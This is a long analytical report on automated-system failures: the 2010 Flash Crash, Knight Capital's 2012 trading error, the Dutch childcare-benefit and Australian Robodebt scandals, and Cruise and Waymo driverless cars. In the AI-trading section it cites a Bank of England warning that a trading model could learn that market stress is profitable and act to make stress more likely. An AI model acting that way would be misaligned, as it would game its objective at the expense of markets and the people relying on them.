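News reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas, although the joint report did not name it. The company replied that it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the E-mini that day, according to CNNMoney (2010). Its order was 1.3% of the day's 5.7 million contracts, a total given in Senate testimony by Duffy (2010), the chairman of CME's parent company. That percentage makes the order look too small, because fast traders buy and resell the same contracts many times, while the fund company only sold.

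Kirilenko and colleagues found that the fast traders and market makers in the E-mini never held a combined net position of more than 6,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed an order for 75,000. The most active of them traded in the same pattern during the crash as on the three days before, so they did not start the fall by suddenly changing their behaviour, but they did not stop it either. The study is not independent support for the regulators, because the regulators drew on an early version of it and all four researchers had worked for the CFTC as staff or contractors.

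Large orders often cause no trouble, but Waddell & Reed's sale produced the largest change in any trader's daily E-mini position that year. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* claims that firms like Waddell & Reed may make dozens or even hundreds of similar trades a year without problems, which is doubtful for a sale of this size. Still, the order probably did so much damage only because the market was nervous, and Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded that there was "no one culprit".

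Menkveld and Yueshen propose another mechanism in *A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*. Traders normally keep prices in line across exchanges by buying where something is cheap and selling where it is expensive. If they stop, a large seller has to rely on the buyers in one place. An INSEAD Knowledge article on this research reports that prices had drifted apart across exchanges just before the crash, and that the shares whose prices diverged first were also the first to crash. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence suggestive. Their explanation is consistent with the regulators' account, because a large order does more harm in a market cut off from other buyers.

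In April 2015 British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, at the request of the United States. American authorities accused him of spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. On the day of the crash, his program kept several very large sell orders in the E-mini market, always a few price steps away from the current trading price. The program changed the orders more than 81,000 times but sold only 81 contracts. At times his orders made up 20–29% of all offers to sell, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016).

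The 2010 investigators had the complete record of orders but did not look for spoofing, as the CFTC's former acting chief economist told Treasury & Risk (2015). Their failure to mention Sarao is therefore not evidence that he was harmless. Aldrich and colleagues examined the orders down to the millisecond and considered it "highly unlikely" that his could have caused the crash, because orders that far from the current price had almost no effect on later prices. They found that the large sell order and the unsettled market were enough to explain the crash, though they admit that nobody can rule out that some program reacted to Sarao's orders.

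Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders that day, which is not the same as causing the crash. His program's orders were worth at most about $200 million, compared with $4.1 billion for the fund company's, and the program cancelled them at 2:40, just before the steepest part of the fall. He was ordered to pay more than $38 million. In 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention, after he had already spent four months in jail and helped the government find other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

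### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The Flash Crash involved many firms' programs, but a mistake by one firm, Knight Capital, was enough to cause an accident on 1 August 2012. Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in shares listed in the United States. Its software split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old part of the software, called Power Peg, counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight retired Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counting function elsewhere and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

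In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new trading scheme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its programmers reused Power Peg's old activation signal for the new code. A technician then missed one of the eight servers when copying the code, and nobody checked his work. The Patriot's programmers had made a similar mistake when they updated only some of the places in the code that needed the new clock routine.

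When the market opened, the eighth server received the signal, started Power Peg and kept sending orders, because it received no notice that the customers' orders were complete. The software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) found that Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but did not own. Knight lost more than $460 million getting rid of these positions, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

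Between 8:01 and the opening at 9:30, Knight's system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on them, since such messages were not designed as alerts and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not shown on the monitoring screen or connected to anything that could stop the orders.

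Technicians searched for the fault while the software was still trading. They suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers began running Power Peg as well. Knight had no written procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Such a procedure would have limited the loss even if nobody understood the cause.

The SEC concluded that a second person checking the installation could have prevented the incident. That is probably true, but Perrow's theory of normal accidents also fits, because the unused code, the moved counter and the reused signal did no harm until they combined. Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk accidentally used test data in the real market, and it fixed that problem without asking what else could send mistaken orders.

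The losses brought Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors rescued it within days with $400 million, and in July 2013 it merged with GETCO, a high-frequency trading firm. Knight settled the SEC's charges for $12 million without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under a rule, adopted by the SEC six months after the Flash Crash, that requires brokers to have controls against such errors (SEC, 2013). Before the accident, Knight's own reviewers had decided that the firm complied with the rule.

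### Do circuit breakers work?

A circuit breaker is a rule that halts trading when prices move too far or too fast. The CME safeguard of 2010 paused trading in the E-mini when a chain of automatic sell orders was about to push its price down by more than six index points. During the pause, traders could place, change or cancel orders but not trade, and an auction then set a new starting price. The pause gave buyers a few seconds to notice that the price was low and stopped the fast traders from trading contracts among themselves.

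The timing of the 2010 recovery is the best-known evidence for circuit breakers. The price had fallen nearly 5% in the three and a half minutes before the pause and began to recover almost immediately afterwards. Aldrich and colleagues suggest another possible cause of the recovery. Reports of some share trades had been arriving later and later, so traders may have withdrawn because they could not trust the prices they saw. Soon after the pause, the reporting system began marking these trades as delayed, which may have reassured traders. The researchers call this idea preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary for the recovery, even if it was not sufficient.

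The market-wide circuit breaker for American stocks was not triggered that day because the fall never reached its threshold. Regulators have since lowered the first threshold to a 7% fall in the S&P 500, which stops trading for 15 minutes. The breaker halted trading four times in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread, and the market still closed more than 5% down on all four days. A pause can bring back buyers scared off by a malfunction, but it does not remove the cause of a fall driven by bad news.

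A badly chosen circuit-breaker threshold can speed up a fall in prices. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. Investors apparently hurried to sell before the second limit locked them in. The market closed early twice in four days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading, and the authorities suspended the rule. Circuit breakers therefore seem to work best when faults are brief and traders expect to sell again soon.

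### AI models that trade alike

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that if many firms relied on similar AI models or data, they might take similar positions and sell at the same time in a crisis. It also said a trading model could learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make stress more likely. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the largest economies, reported that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring AI and lacked data on which firms depended on the same suppliers. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised British regulators for waiting to see what happened and called for stress tests designed around AI.

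Similar trading models can be a risk even if each firm is careful. In 2010, fast traders held at most 6,000 E-mini contracts, so a fund that sells 5,000 stays within that amount. But if 15 funds use models that each trigger a sale of 5,000 within the same few minutes, together they recreate the 75,000-contract sell order of 2010, though no fund has placed a large order. A limit on each fund's program would not prevent this common-mode failure, but a halt by the exchange could interrupt it.

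The Bank and the Board based these warnings on what could happen, not on a crash that AI trading models had already caused. In May 2023, the S&P 500 dipped by about 0.3% for only minutes after a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, appeared. When the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value on one day in January 2025, investors were reacting to news about DeepSeek, a cheap Chinese AI model, not to an AI failure.

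For a state, the more serious danger is that an enemy causes a crash on purpose. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported explosions at the White House. A group that supported the Syrian government claimed responsibility. American share prices dropped about 1% and recovered within minutes once the agency denied the report. The Flash Crash was also too short to do lasting damage to the economy, but a similar fall during a war or a banking crisis might last longer, because investors would have real reasons to stay out of the market.

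### From flash crash to "flash war"

Writers on military AI took up the Flash Crash because it is a documented case of competing programs producing a result that none of their owners wanted. Paul Scharre, who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, popularized the comparison in *Army of None* (2018) between the crash and a "flash war", in which rival automated systems would escalate a conflict before any leader could intervene. As in a market, each side would keep its programs secret, so nobody could test in advance how they would behave together.

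The comparison with war fails when it comes to how the Flash Crash ended. The CME could stop every E-mini trader at once because they all used its computers and had accepted its rules. No referee can halt the fighting between two armies, and a state that stops first may fear that the other will take advantage. The damage from a missile strike also can't be reversed the way exchanges could cancel thousands of trades made at absurd prices.

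Trading is also faster than most military action. Trades take effect in milliseconds, while most aircraft and missiles need minutes or hours to arrive, which leaves some time between moves. Cyberattacks are closer to trading because software on both sides can act almost instantly. Stopping an automated system also has opposite effects in the two settings. Traders who switched off their programs in 2010 made the crash worse by removing buyers, whereas an armed drone that stops when it meets something unexpected usually makes escalation less likely, though it may leave its own side undefended.

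Knight Capital is a better guide to what a state can do when no outside authority can intervene. The firm could have protected itself with a limit that automatically stopped its own orders, whatever the exchange or its competitors did. A military equivalent would be a cap on how many targets a system may attack, or how far it may go, before a person has to approve more. A state can adopt such a cap without an enemy's agreement, but an enemy who discovers it can send more targets than it allows, as might happen to an air-defence battery under a mass drone attack.

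## Welfare systems that wrongly accused citizens: the Netherlands and Australia

The Dutch and Australian governments wrongly demanded money from benefit claimants for years, despite warnings from lawyers, tribunals and ombudsmen. Knight Capital's staff, by comparison, stopped their software in 45 minutes. The Dutch tax authority used a model with some machine learning to choose which claims to check. Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, was simple automation, and its main fault was a division calculation. No outsider interfered with either system, whereas an OpenAI agent entered an Australian Medicare portal in 2026.

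### How Dutch parents became fraud suspects

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of parents' childcare costs, up to 96% for families on low incomes and about a third for those on high incomes. It pays in advance and works out the correct amount afterwards, so some parents have to repay money. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the government began to enforce the rules much more harshly in 2011 because it feared fraud.

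In 2013 the tax authority introduced its risk classification model, which scored each application for the risk that it contained errors. Part of the model adjusted its own rules from experience. One input was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and non-citizens received higher scores. A press report in the AI Incident Database instead lists dual nationality and low income as major risk indicators. Amnesty's description of the nationality input is probably more reliable because it draws on an investigation by the Dutch Data Protection Authority.

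A high score led the authority to suspend payments and pass the file to an official, who could not see what had raised the score. The official asked the parents for more evidence, and parents who asked what was missing often got no answer. A missing signature, or a late payment of the parents' own share, was enough for the authority to reclaim everything it had paid.

Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even the smallest error. If that parent had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, officials also assumed, without checking, deliberate intent or gross negligence. The parent then could not repay in instalments. These thresholds affected poor families most. If childcare costs €12,000 a year, a low-income family receives up to €11,520, which is above the first threshold, while a high-income family receives about €4,000.

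The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to reclaim as much as possible. Amnesty describes parents who lost their jobs and homes, fell ill, or got divorced.

Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the Dutch benefits system could quickly push people into serious financial trouble. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had acted unlawfully and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice. A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. Rutte's party won the election already due two months later, and he led the next government. Palmen later became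 the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents.

### What the model contributed

Amnesty calls the model a small but important part of the scandal, and it could not have caused all the harm. In one case before The Hague District Court, the authority had reclaimed money from a mother for 2007, six years before the model existed. The 232 families in the Ombudsman's report came under suspicion because they used the same childminding agency, not because of a risk score.

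The model could still make unfair enforcement worse, because a self-learning system can rate a group as riskier simply because officials checked it more in the past. Suppose two groups of 10,000 parents each make errors in 10% of applications. If officials check 2,000 parents in the first group and 1,000 in the second, they will find about 200 errors in the first and 100 in the second. A model that learns from errors found per applicant will rate the first group as twice as risky, and officials will check it even more. Counting errors per check would give the correct rate of 10% for both groups. It is unclear whether this happened with the Dutch model.

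The score predicted errors, most of which are not fraud. A parent who forgets a signature and a gang that claims benefits for invented children may both submit inaccurate applications. An official could have told them apart, but the rules gave officials little reason to try.

### Compensation

Parents could apply for compensation until the end of 2023. About 69,000 people did, and the government recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims, according to the government statement *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). It had assessed all the victims by February 2026, though about 7,400 had objected to the result. Each victim receives at least €30,000. About 60% received exactly that, and the average is about €40,400, according to official answers published by the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer, 2026). These payments totalled more than €1.7 billion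 by the end of 2025.

Parents who lost more, such as a house or a job, can claim extra. Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026) reports that about 19,000 had done so by March 2026 and that 3,300 had received compensation. About 9,000 were waiting for a committee that calculates each parent's actual loss, and the last of them would have waited 15 years at its current pace. The government therefore asked them to switch to one of two faster routes, which mostly pay standard amounts.

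The faster routes are also behind schedule. The foundation that runs one of them settles about 300 claims a month but would have to settle at least 675 to meet the government's target of finishing by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). At 300 a month, it would finish around the middle of 2029.

Courts disagree about whether to impose penalty payments on the authority for slow decisions. In June 2026 the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, found that decisions on parents' actual losses had come to a complete standstill. It stopped imposing the payments because they had not sped up the process. A lower court continued to impose them, at €50 a day up to €15,000, as Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports. It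 argued that parents could not otherwise enforce a judgment, and pointed out that the Council of State itself had stressed the value of dissent after the scandal.

The whole operation should cost €11.6 billion, according to the *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Financiën en Nationale Schuld (IX)* (2026) by the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch court of audit. That is about €270,000 for each recognised parent, though the total also covers costs such as debt relief, support and legal aid. The auditors say that repairing this and other past mistakes takes up much of the finance ministry's capacity while it also has to replace old computer systems.

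Some of the compensation may have gone to the wrong people. In 2026 a court found that a family that had received more than €690,000 had not been treated with bias. Welingelichte Kringen's *Hoofdprijs*, which summarises reporting by the newspaper NRC, says that thousands of others may have received money by mistake. The government had assumed that the tax authority stopped payments without warning. The authority's records of outgoing letters, which auditors did not examine until 2025, showed that it had repeatedly asked for evidence. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and expects to appeal.

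The cost to the state may also grow. The Hague District Court has held the state liable for harm to the children of one affected mother, though it called the case exceptional (Blik op Nieuws, *Staat ook aansprakelijk voor schade die kinderen van specifieke toeslagenouder hebben geleden*). In October, the government sent parliament a bill that would set clearer steps and deadlines for parents and local councils (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

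### Robodebt's averaging error

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the benefit falls as earnings rise. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared these reports with yearly income figures from the tax office, going back to the financial year 2010–11. Staff had previously looked into about 20,000 discrepancies a year, but by late 2016 the automated system was sending about 20,000 letters a week.

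If a person did not supply fortnightly figures, the program spread their yearly income evenly over the period of employment. This is accurate for someone with steady pay, but many people claim benefits because their work is irregular.

For example, a seasonal worker earns A$13,000 in 13 fortnights, A$1,000 in each, and nothing in the other 13. She claims benefits only while she has no work, but her employer reports the job as lasting all year. Suppose the full benefit is A$540 a fortnight, and she loses 60 cents of it for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.)

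| Per fortnight | 13 working fortnights | 13 idle fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings assumed by the program | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | A$0 | A$540 |
| Benefit due if she had earned A$500 | A$300 | A$300 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | A$240 |

The program calculates that she owes 13 × A$240, or A$3,120, although she received exactly what the law allowed. If its assumption were applied consistently, the calculation would also show that she could have claimed A$300 in each working fortnight, or A$3,900 in total. That is more than the supposed debt, but she did not claim it and will not receive it.

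In this example, the tax office's yearly total and her fortnightly reports were both correct. The error came from how the two were compared, so better data entry would not have prevented it.

### The Royal Commission and the repayments

Robodebt ran until November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. It ended after the government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income was not enough to prove a debt.

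A royal commission, Australia's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported on the Robodebt scheme in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", words Prime Minister Albanese quoted in his statement on the findings, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission heard from mothers whose children had killed themselves after receiving debt notices, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

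Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that income averaging would not comply with the law. The commission found that the proposal later went to Cabinet without this warning, and that Scott Morrison, then the responsible minister and later prime minister, had allowed Cabinet to be misled. Morrison rejects the finding.

Andrew Wilkie, a member of parliament, says he also alerted ministers and the Ombudsman from 2016 (Wilkie, 2023, *Royal commission blows lid on Robodebt*). From 2017 a tribunal repeatedly ruled against averaging in individual cases. The department accepted these decisions without appealing, so no higher court could rule on the whole scheme. In 2018 a law firm advised in a draft that the method was unlawful, but the department never asked for a final version. The commission also criticised the offices of the Ombudsman and the information commissioner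 (barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*), which should have provided an independent check.

In 2020 the Australian government agreed to refund what it had collected, about A$751 million from 381,000 people. A class action settlement added A$112 million, an average of less than A$300 per person before legal costs. SBS reported that the royal commission opposed a further compensation scheme as too complex and preferred higher welfare payments for everyone. But the commission's evidence about what officials had known helped the claimants reopen the case. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

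A sealed chapter of the commission's report recommended civil and criminal action against individuals. Parts of the report went to the federal police, the anti-corruption commission and two other bodies, according to The New Daily (2023). In 2024, a public service inquiry found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct 97 times. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate but reversed that decision in 2025.

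### What failed

| Possible cause | Netherlands | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nationality raised the risk score, and officials could not see the reasons | The program assumed equal earnings in every fortnight |
| Law | Officials read it as requiring full repayment after a small error | It did not allow debts based on averaging alone |
| Burden of proof | Parents had to prove their claim without knowing what was missing | Recipients had to find old payslips |
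| Warnings | Advisory bodies, the Ombudsman and an internal memo, 2016–2017 | Lawyers and tribunals from 2014 onwards |

The software mattered more in Australia than in the Netherlands. If the Australian scheme had used correct fortnightly incomes, the seasonal worker would have had no debt, and most of the false claims would have disappeared. The Dutch tax authority was ruining families before it had the model. If it had reclaimed only the amount affected by an error, even a badly biased risk score would usually have led to an annoying check instead of a debt of tens of thousands of euros. Dutch judges share the blame because the Council of State accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until 2019.

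Whether the software's mistakes stood depended on who had to prove the debt. Suppose 100 people receive a false debt notice and 40 of them cannot find their old payslips. Those 40 false debts stand if the recipients have to disprove them, but none should stand if the department has to prove them. Putting the burden on citizens also hides the error rate, because people who give up and pay a false debt look the same in the statistics as people who owed the money.

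Both failures lasted so long because officials ignored warnings. Several of the people in charge had received written advice that the practice was unlawful, so automation bias describes them poorly. It describes the Dutch reviewers better, but they were also following harsh rules, and nobody has separated the effect of the bias from that of the rules.

### Effects on public trust

The effect of these scandals on trust in government is hard to measure. Surveys by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, found that about 49% of people in the Netherlands had high or moderately high trust in the national government in 2021 and 44% in 2023. In Australia, the share rose from about 38% to 46%, although the second survey came only months after the royal commission's report. These figures cannot show how much either scandal reduced trust, because the first survey took place after both had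 become public. Other things may also have affected the results, including Australia's change of government in 2022 and, in both countries, the pandemic and the cost of living.

Behaviour could be better evidence, because someone who no longer trusts the tax authority may stop claiming benefits. About 3% of eligible Dutch families do not claim childcare benefit, compared with 12% for the healthcare benefit, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). The low figure suggests that fear has not driven parents away in large numbers, but childcare benefit is worth so much that many can hardly afford to refuse it. The government does not know how many people avoid benefits for fear of having to repay them.

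In an experiment published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc gave people in the Netherlands advice from an algorithm or a human expert. Members of the public followed the advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The researchers did not find this pattern when they repeated the test with 1,345 civil servants soon after the scandal. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they had not tested civil servants before the scandal, so officials may already have differed from the public.

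### Effects on the use of algorithms

The effect on Dutch fraud control is better documented. The benefits office stopped its intensive checks in 2020 because of the affair and began to restart them in stages only in 2025, as Accountancy Vanmorgen reports. This left the state less able to detect fraud. The office paid out about €20.7 billion in benefits in 2024, and the government says it cannot estimate how much it loses to fraud and errors.

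The Dutch government opened a public register of its algorithms in 2022, which makes outside checks possible but does not ensure that the algorithms are lawful or accurate. That year, the court of audit found that only three of the nine government algorithms it examined met its basic requirements. A Dutch court had already stopped SyRI, a separate system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020 because it violated the right to privacy. That ruling came before the government resigned, so the childcare affair was not the only reason for closer scrutiny of government algorithms. The EU's AI Act classifies systems that decide who may receive essential public benefits as high-risk, so they must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and human oversight once those rules apply.

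Amsterdam tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to predict which welfare applications needed investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw described the project in 2025. The model did not use nationality, but early tests still found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often. The developers corrected the training data. In a live trial in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it did no better than caseworkers. The city abandoned it. Removing a sensitive input does not guarantee equal treatment, but a trial that officials are free to stop can catch the problem before it does serious harm.

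Public agencies in Denmark, France, Spain and Serbia still used algorithms to look for benefit fraud four years after the Dutch government resigned, according to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*. It cites campaign groups and a 2023 journalistic investigation, which found that the systems appeared to flag some groups disproportionately. NL Times (2026) reported in May that a Dutch commission had called for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination.

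The Dutch government still pays the benefits in advance and corrects the amount later. In 2024 it issued 576,000 high repayment demands. Many of these may be correct, but each one puts a household at risk of debt. The government plans to replace childcare benefit with direct payments to childcare providers, which would remove the main source of the problem for parents.

### Cancelled payments in Australia

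In August 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported on another automated system in Australian welfare, the Targeted Compliance Framework. It records when unemployed people miss appointments or fail to apply for enough jobs, and repeated failures can end their payments. Parliament changed the law in 2022 to require officials to use their discretion before cancelling a payment, but nobody updated the software, which kept cancelling payments automatically. By July 2024 it had unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

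The government had learned some lessons from Robodebt. The employment department paused these cancellations before a court forced it to, and there were far fewer victims than Robodebt's 400,000. The Ombudsman's office, which the royal commission had criticised, this time found plainly that the decisions were unlawful. But losing a whole payment can be worse than receiving a debt notice, because a person with no savings may be unable to pay the next week's rent, and a refund arrives too late to prevent that.

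The software had again failed to follow the law, but for a different reason. Lawyers checked Robodebt's method against the law in 2014, and officials set their advice aside. In 2022, a routine check of the program against the new law would probably have caught the error.

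## Driverless cars in the United States and China

Accidents involving driverless cars show what happens when people are fairly free to reject an automated system. Passengers can refuse to ride, whereas Australians on benefits could not opt out of a faulty welfare program. Pedestrians still have to share the road with the cars, but a regulator can withdraw the cars' permit within a day.

Driverless cars combine machine learning with fixed rules. In cars operated by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary, a trained model predicted how other road users would move, and rules determined what the car did after a collision.

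### How a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Cruise taxi with nobody on board ran over a woman in San Francisco and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. Cruise (2024) later released two investigations it had commissioned. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and Exponent, an engineering consultancy, examined the crash. The Carnegie Mellon engineer Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, built a single timeline from both, part of which runs as follows:

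| Seconds from impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The car predicts that the woman will cross its lane, and keeps accelerating |
| −4.7 | She stops in the next lane, blocked by oncoming traffic |
| −2.9 | A Nissan with a human driver hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph |
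| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good |

The woman was crossing against a red signal. The car correctly predicted that she would leave its lane in time, and it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in front of it. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit her, the car predicted paths for her and the Nissan that crossed, but its software did not account for a possible collision between them. After the Nissan hit her, the software recognised her only intermittently.

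Exponent concluded that the Cruise car might have hit her even if it had reacted to the first collision. But Koopman cites a statement elsewhere in Exponent's report that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. A simple calculation supports this. At 18.4 mph, a car that brakes hard on a dry road (at 0.8 g) stops in about 14 feet, so the Cruise car had roughly a quarter of a second to react, and it took about half a second. Few human drivers could have reacted in time either, but developers claim fast reactions as one of the advantages of driverless cars.

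The dragging was easier to avoid. The software used an object's last tracked position before impact to work out where it had hit the car. The woman was so close that the laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. The rules required an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision they required the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map it did not register this and drove on at up to 7.7 mph. One of its cameras showed her legs the whole time. The car stopped only because a wheel was slipping against her body, and it might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

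Exponent found no broken part and no software fault in the narrow sense. The car was tightly coupled, with only a twentieth of a second between its stop and its next move. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. He suspects that Cruise designed its cars to clear the road quickly because the public had criticised earlier ones for blocking traffic.

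### What Cruise left out

The remote staff saw the accident almost live, but managers in San Francisco did not receive a clear account of the dragging until 3:45 the next morning. As with the analyst's note about the Minab school, the information did not reach the people who needed it. By the time Cruise met regulators later that day, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging.

Cruise's managers were preoccupied with news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They decided to show regulators the full video and let it "speak for itself". Poor internet connections interrupted the video in several meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. City officials, who saw the video clearly, noticed the car's second movement at once and asked to watch it again. Cruise gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, a copy of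 the video that day but left the dragging out of two written reports. Journalists saw a shorter version without the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because the car's behaviour suggested that others in the fleet might also respond dangerously to accidents with pedestrians, and because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging. Koopman argues that this failure contributed more to Cruise's shutdown than the crash did. That is plausible, but the DMV saw the full video clearly only in mid-October, so either reason could explain the timing of the suspension. Cruise might have lost its permits even if it had been candid, though it would probably have had a better chance of getting them back.

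Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, pointed out that the firm was working for both Cruise and GM and that its report omitted GM's internal discussions. The later criminal case further weakens the firm's conclusion. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, Cruise accepted responsibility for a charge that includes intent to obstruct or influence the investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. Cruise may have had other reasons to settle, but its admission against its own interest is stronger evidence than a report it paid for.

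NHTSA imposed a separate penalty of $1.5 million. Both sums were tiny compared with the nearly $10 billion that GM had spent on Cruise since 2016, according to IoT World Today's *GM Stops Funding Cruise Self-Driving Taxis*. Losing the permits harmed Cruise far more. The company recalled 950 cars, dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, and its chief executive resigned, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

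GM stopped funding Cruise's driverless taxi business in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand and growing competition (GM, 2024). It did not mention the crash, but the crash probably made both problems worse, because Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless business in California while its main competitor, Waymo, kept expanding.

### Waymo's record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, publishes its crash rates. It released its latest figures in June 2026, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). They cover 220.6 million miles without a human driver in five urban areas, up to the end of March. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

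| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 | −94% |
| Any injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | −82% |

The first row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 83% to 99%, which is large even at the low end. Deaths alone are too rare to compare. A little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven on American roads, so human drivers would be expected to have only two or three fatal crashes over this distance.

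The human rates come from police records in the areas where Waymo operates. Researchers excluded motorways and gave more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human rate for all injuries because an estimated 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 73% rather than 82%. The other two rows are uncorrected. The comparison does not adjust for the time of day, and the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. That average is the right standard for judging whether Waymo makes today's roads safer, but it does not show well whether Waymo drives as well as a careful taxi driver.

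Waymo's reduction in injury crashes depends as much on the human benchmark as on its own performance. Its rate for all injuries is similar in San Francisco (0.70) and Los Angeles (0.91), but the human rates are 7.25 and 2.42, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 62% in Los Angeles. The reduction also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 13 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 340, but 73 rear-end crashes, against an expected 139.

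Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, made its own assessment in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Its staff went through the crash reports and judged which crashes a human driver would probably have reported to the police. They counted 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.3 per million. This check is useful but not fully independent, because the crash reports and the mileage come from Waymo.

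Cruise gave NHTSA false information in the same kind of report, but the omission would hardly have affected a count of crashes because Cruise did report the collision and the injury. Hiding an entire crash in which someone was injured would be harder, since police, hospitals and victims would also know about it.

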